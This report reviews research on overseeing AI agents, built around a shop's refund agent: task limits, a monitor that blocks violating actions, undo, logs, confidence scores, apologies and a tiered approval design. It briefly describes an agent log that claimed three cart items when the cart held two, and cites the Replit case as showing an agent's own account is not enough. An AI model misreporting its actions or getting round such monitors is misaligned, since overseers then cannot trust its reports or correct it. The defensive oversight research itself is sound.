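A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Although the numbers are small, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. In the betting game, by contrast, people stayed cautious for dozens of questions after a series of confident errors. Lowering a bet takes no effort, while checking code takes minutes, so people may distrust an agent for much longer than they are willing to check its work.

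### Limits set for each task

A limit can stop a bad action even when nobody is paying attention. In the invoice example, the user set a limit by asking for summary totals only. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does, tracks which files contain data from which sources, and compares each pending action with the user's instruction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the rate of unsafe effects with one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The test involved no users, so it does not show whether people would think of the right limits.

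Other evidence also favours preventing bad actions over relying on people to correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct them.

A product could also ask for approval only when an action is risky. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is the only approach that promises both strong security and few interruptions, but no product in the survey used it yet. Simple limits are easier to build. If the shop caps the agent's unreviewed refunds at $2,000 a day, a fault that keeps refunding water bottles will stop after 37 refunds.

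### Undo

Undo can replace a confirmation if it restores what was there before. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, which the shop could use to classify its own actions.

| Class | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Cancelling a refund that is still waiting to go out |
| Compensation | Asking the customer to pay back a refund she has received |
| Difficult recovery | Tracing money sent to a stranger's account |
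| Irreversible | Showing one customer's address to another |

The paper argues that an agent should act alone only if the system has more than an undo command. It also needs a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested recovery procedure, and a way to protect work done since. For example, restoring yesterday's database would remove a wrong entry but also erase today's orders. The paper's experiments test whether recovery works, not whether people trust an agent more when they can undo its actions.

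Few systems offer such recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included some way to roll back, and even fewer included a way to reverse a payment or deletion.

Undo also depends on someone noticing the error in time. A customer who expects $54 will complain if she gets $5 but may not if she gets $540, so the shop's own software or staff have to look for overpayments while a refund is waiting to go out.

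### Logs and handing over to a person

Reading a log of the agent's actions to find errors is slow and can mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, approve its actions and take over the browser at any time. Even so, ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

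The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But if such a display makes people more confident without helping them catch more errors, it can lead them to trust the agent more than they should.

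The aquarium task also shows that relying on users to take over works only if they notice that something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed. A clerk who has stopped handling ordinary refunds may no longer remember the policy well enough to decide a difficult case.

Few studies directly test handing a task from an agent to a person. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse case, in which an AI could correct a human. In a simulation, 157 people received a course schedule from an adviser who sometimes overlooked an invalid course. The adviser or the AI always corrected the mistake before the schedule was final. Participants still trusted the adviser less after a mistake, and they did not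 trust the AI more for correcting it.

If customers react to agents in the same way, they will trust the agent somewhat less after watching a clerk correct it, even when the refund is right. The shop can avoid this by having the clerk correct drafts before customers see them. Customers would then base their trust on the combined work of the agent and the clerk, so they would trust the agent too much if the shop later removed the clerk.

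### When a confidence display helps

Confidence scores can help people decide which results to check, but only if bad results tend to get lower scores than good ones. Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds for $9 items, gets ten wrong and gives every refund a confidence of 90%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use them to choose which refunds to check. Now suppose the agent gives 80 refunds a confidence of 97.5%, and two of them are wrong. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 60%, and eight of those are wrong. These scores are also perfectly calibrated and still average 90%, but the clerk can now find eight of the ten errors by checking only the 20 refunds with low scores.

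If a check costs 50 cents and a correction costs $4, as before, checking nothing and checking everything each cost $90, while checking only the 20 doubtful refunds costs $60. But for the $54 water bottle, a check is worthwhile whenever the risk of error exceeds 1%, so the clerk would have to check both groups and the display would save her nothing.

Confidence scores that are too high or too low do harm. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

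| Average confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of the people with miscalibrated scores recognised the problem. In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high or too low and showed them how often the AI was right. About three quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more good advice, so their results were not significantly better. The experiments show that bad scores do harm, but neither included a group that saw no scores, so they don't show whether displaying good scores is better than displaying none.

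Developers can correct this kind of error before users see it. If results marked 80% turn out right 70% of the time, the product can display 70% instead. This fixes calibration but leaves the results in the same order, so failures are no easier to pick out. The repeated-run benchmarks showed that current agents' scores are still weak at separating failures from successes. Developers should therefore test how many failures fall in the low-scoring group before displaying a score.

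### Some control over an imperfect algorithm

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Those who could modify the algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, chose it considerably more often and performed better as a result.

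*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the result with a different task and a plan registered in advance. Its 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus. Before starting, 180 of them were given the choice of using a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Charts of how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9% chose it with them, 60.2% without).

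Control also reduced errors. People who couldn't adjust the model were off by an average of 128 bicycles, compared with 110 for those who could. A third group, which saw every prediction and could change it freely, was off by an average of 100. All three groups did worse than the model alone, so control seems to have helped mainly by getting more people to use the model rather than by improving its predictions.

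This benefit depends on the algorithm being better than its user. If an agent makes more mistakes than the clerk, a feature that leads her to use it more will do harm. The participants had also read about the model's average error but hadn't seen it fail, so the replication doesn't show that control restores trust after a failure. For an agent, the closest equivalent to this control is a draft that the clerk can edit before it goes out, though a refund to the wrong card, unlike a slightly inaccurate bicycle forecast, isn't useful.

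### Explanations and apologies

An explanation can help trust recover after a failure. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when the player called. Half of the players read only "I'm busy", while the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building.

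| Trust from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but with it trust recovered almost completely by the end, and the final difference was significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire given before and after the game provides weaker support, since trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. The robot also had a good reason for its refusal, whereas an agent that sends money to the wrong card has made a mistake that no explanation can justify.

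Apologies have a partial effect at best. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. After a planned failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the delivery task, average trust on a scale of 100 fell from 76.5 to 57.0 and rose to 65.6 after the apology:

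$$\frac{65.6-57.0}{76.5-57.0} \approx 44\%$$

In the counting task, 38% of the lost trust came back. Every participant received the apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have returned without it. Ratings of the robot's friendliness recovered more than ratings of its competence. That was reasonable, since the apology gave no evidence that the robot would do better next time.

The general pattern may carry over to software agents, but the percentages probably don't. A robot in the same room has a body and a face. Players of the firefighting game had to keep working with their robot, while a shop's customer can leave and has her own money at stake. Both experiments took place in single sessions of two hours or less, while an agent may fail several times over months. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews robot research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as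 failures accumulated. In a study that *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites, trust fell further when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it had offered no response.

Evidence on language models is more limited. In Hill, Owen and Hough's *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a chatbot that followed a script for recovering from errors scored 76.7%, compared with 48.9% without the script. But other instances of the same language model gave the scores and no people took part, so the test shows that a chatbot can follow such a script but doesn't show whether users trust the chatbot again afterwards.

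A persuasive apology can also do harm. Even after a long clean record, one failure can justify the clerk checking water bottles again. An apology contains no information about the next refund, so it shouldn't change her estimate of the failure rate. If it reassures her enough to stop checking, the shop loses money on errors she would have caught. An explanation can justify renewed trust if it identifies a cause that engineers have confirmed and fixed. The agent's own account isn't enough, as the Replit case showed.

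### A design for the refund agent

The shop can choose safeguards based on the amount of money involved and how easily it can reverse the action. At a failure rate of 0.41%, a 50-cent check pays for itself on refunds above about $126, where catching an error would save more than about $122.

| Action | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order or drafting a reply | No confirmation, but a record of every tool call |
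| Refund up to $125 | The customer confirms the item, amount and card, and the payment waits an hour before it goes out |
| Refund from $125 to $500 | The same, and a clerk approves it during the hour |
| Refund above $500 | A supervisor approves it |
| Refusal of any amount | The case stays open, and the customer can ask for a person |
| Disclosing another customer's data | Software blocks it, whatever anyone approves |

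The $125 limit assumes that errors are equally common at every amount and that the clerk catches all of them. If she catches half, checking saves money only on refunds above about $250. Asking the customer to confirm can reveal that she wanted a replacement instead of a refund, but she can't be expected to protect the shop's money. Software should therefore compare each refund with the order during the hour's wait and stop any that don't match.

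The clerk's screen should show the customer's message, the delivery date, the relevant policy rule and the exact payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. The screen should include a confidence score only if the score has separated good refunds from bad ones in the shop's own tests. When the agent is unsure, it should hand over the case before any money moves, with a list of what it has already done.

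Only about one in 244 of the refunds the clerk sees will be wrong (0.41%), so her attention is likely to drift. The shop could occasionally add a wrong draft to her queue, with the payment disabled, and record how many she catches. That would be a better measure of her checking than her own confidence. The shop should also have her check a random sample of the small refunds, because otherwise nobody would notice if the failure rate rose after a model update.

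When the agent sends money to the wrong card, the shop should admit the mistake in its message, say what happened to the money and name someone who can help. It should not promise that this will never happen again, because at this failure rate the mistake will recur.
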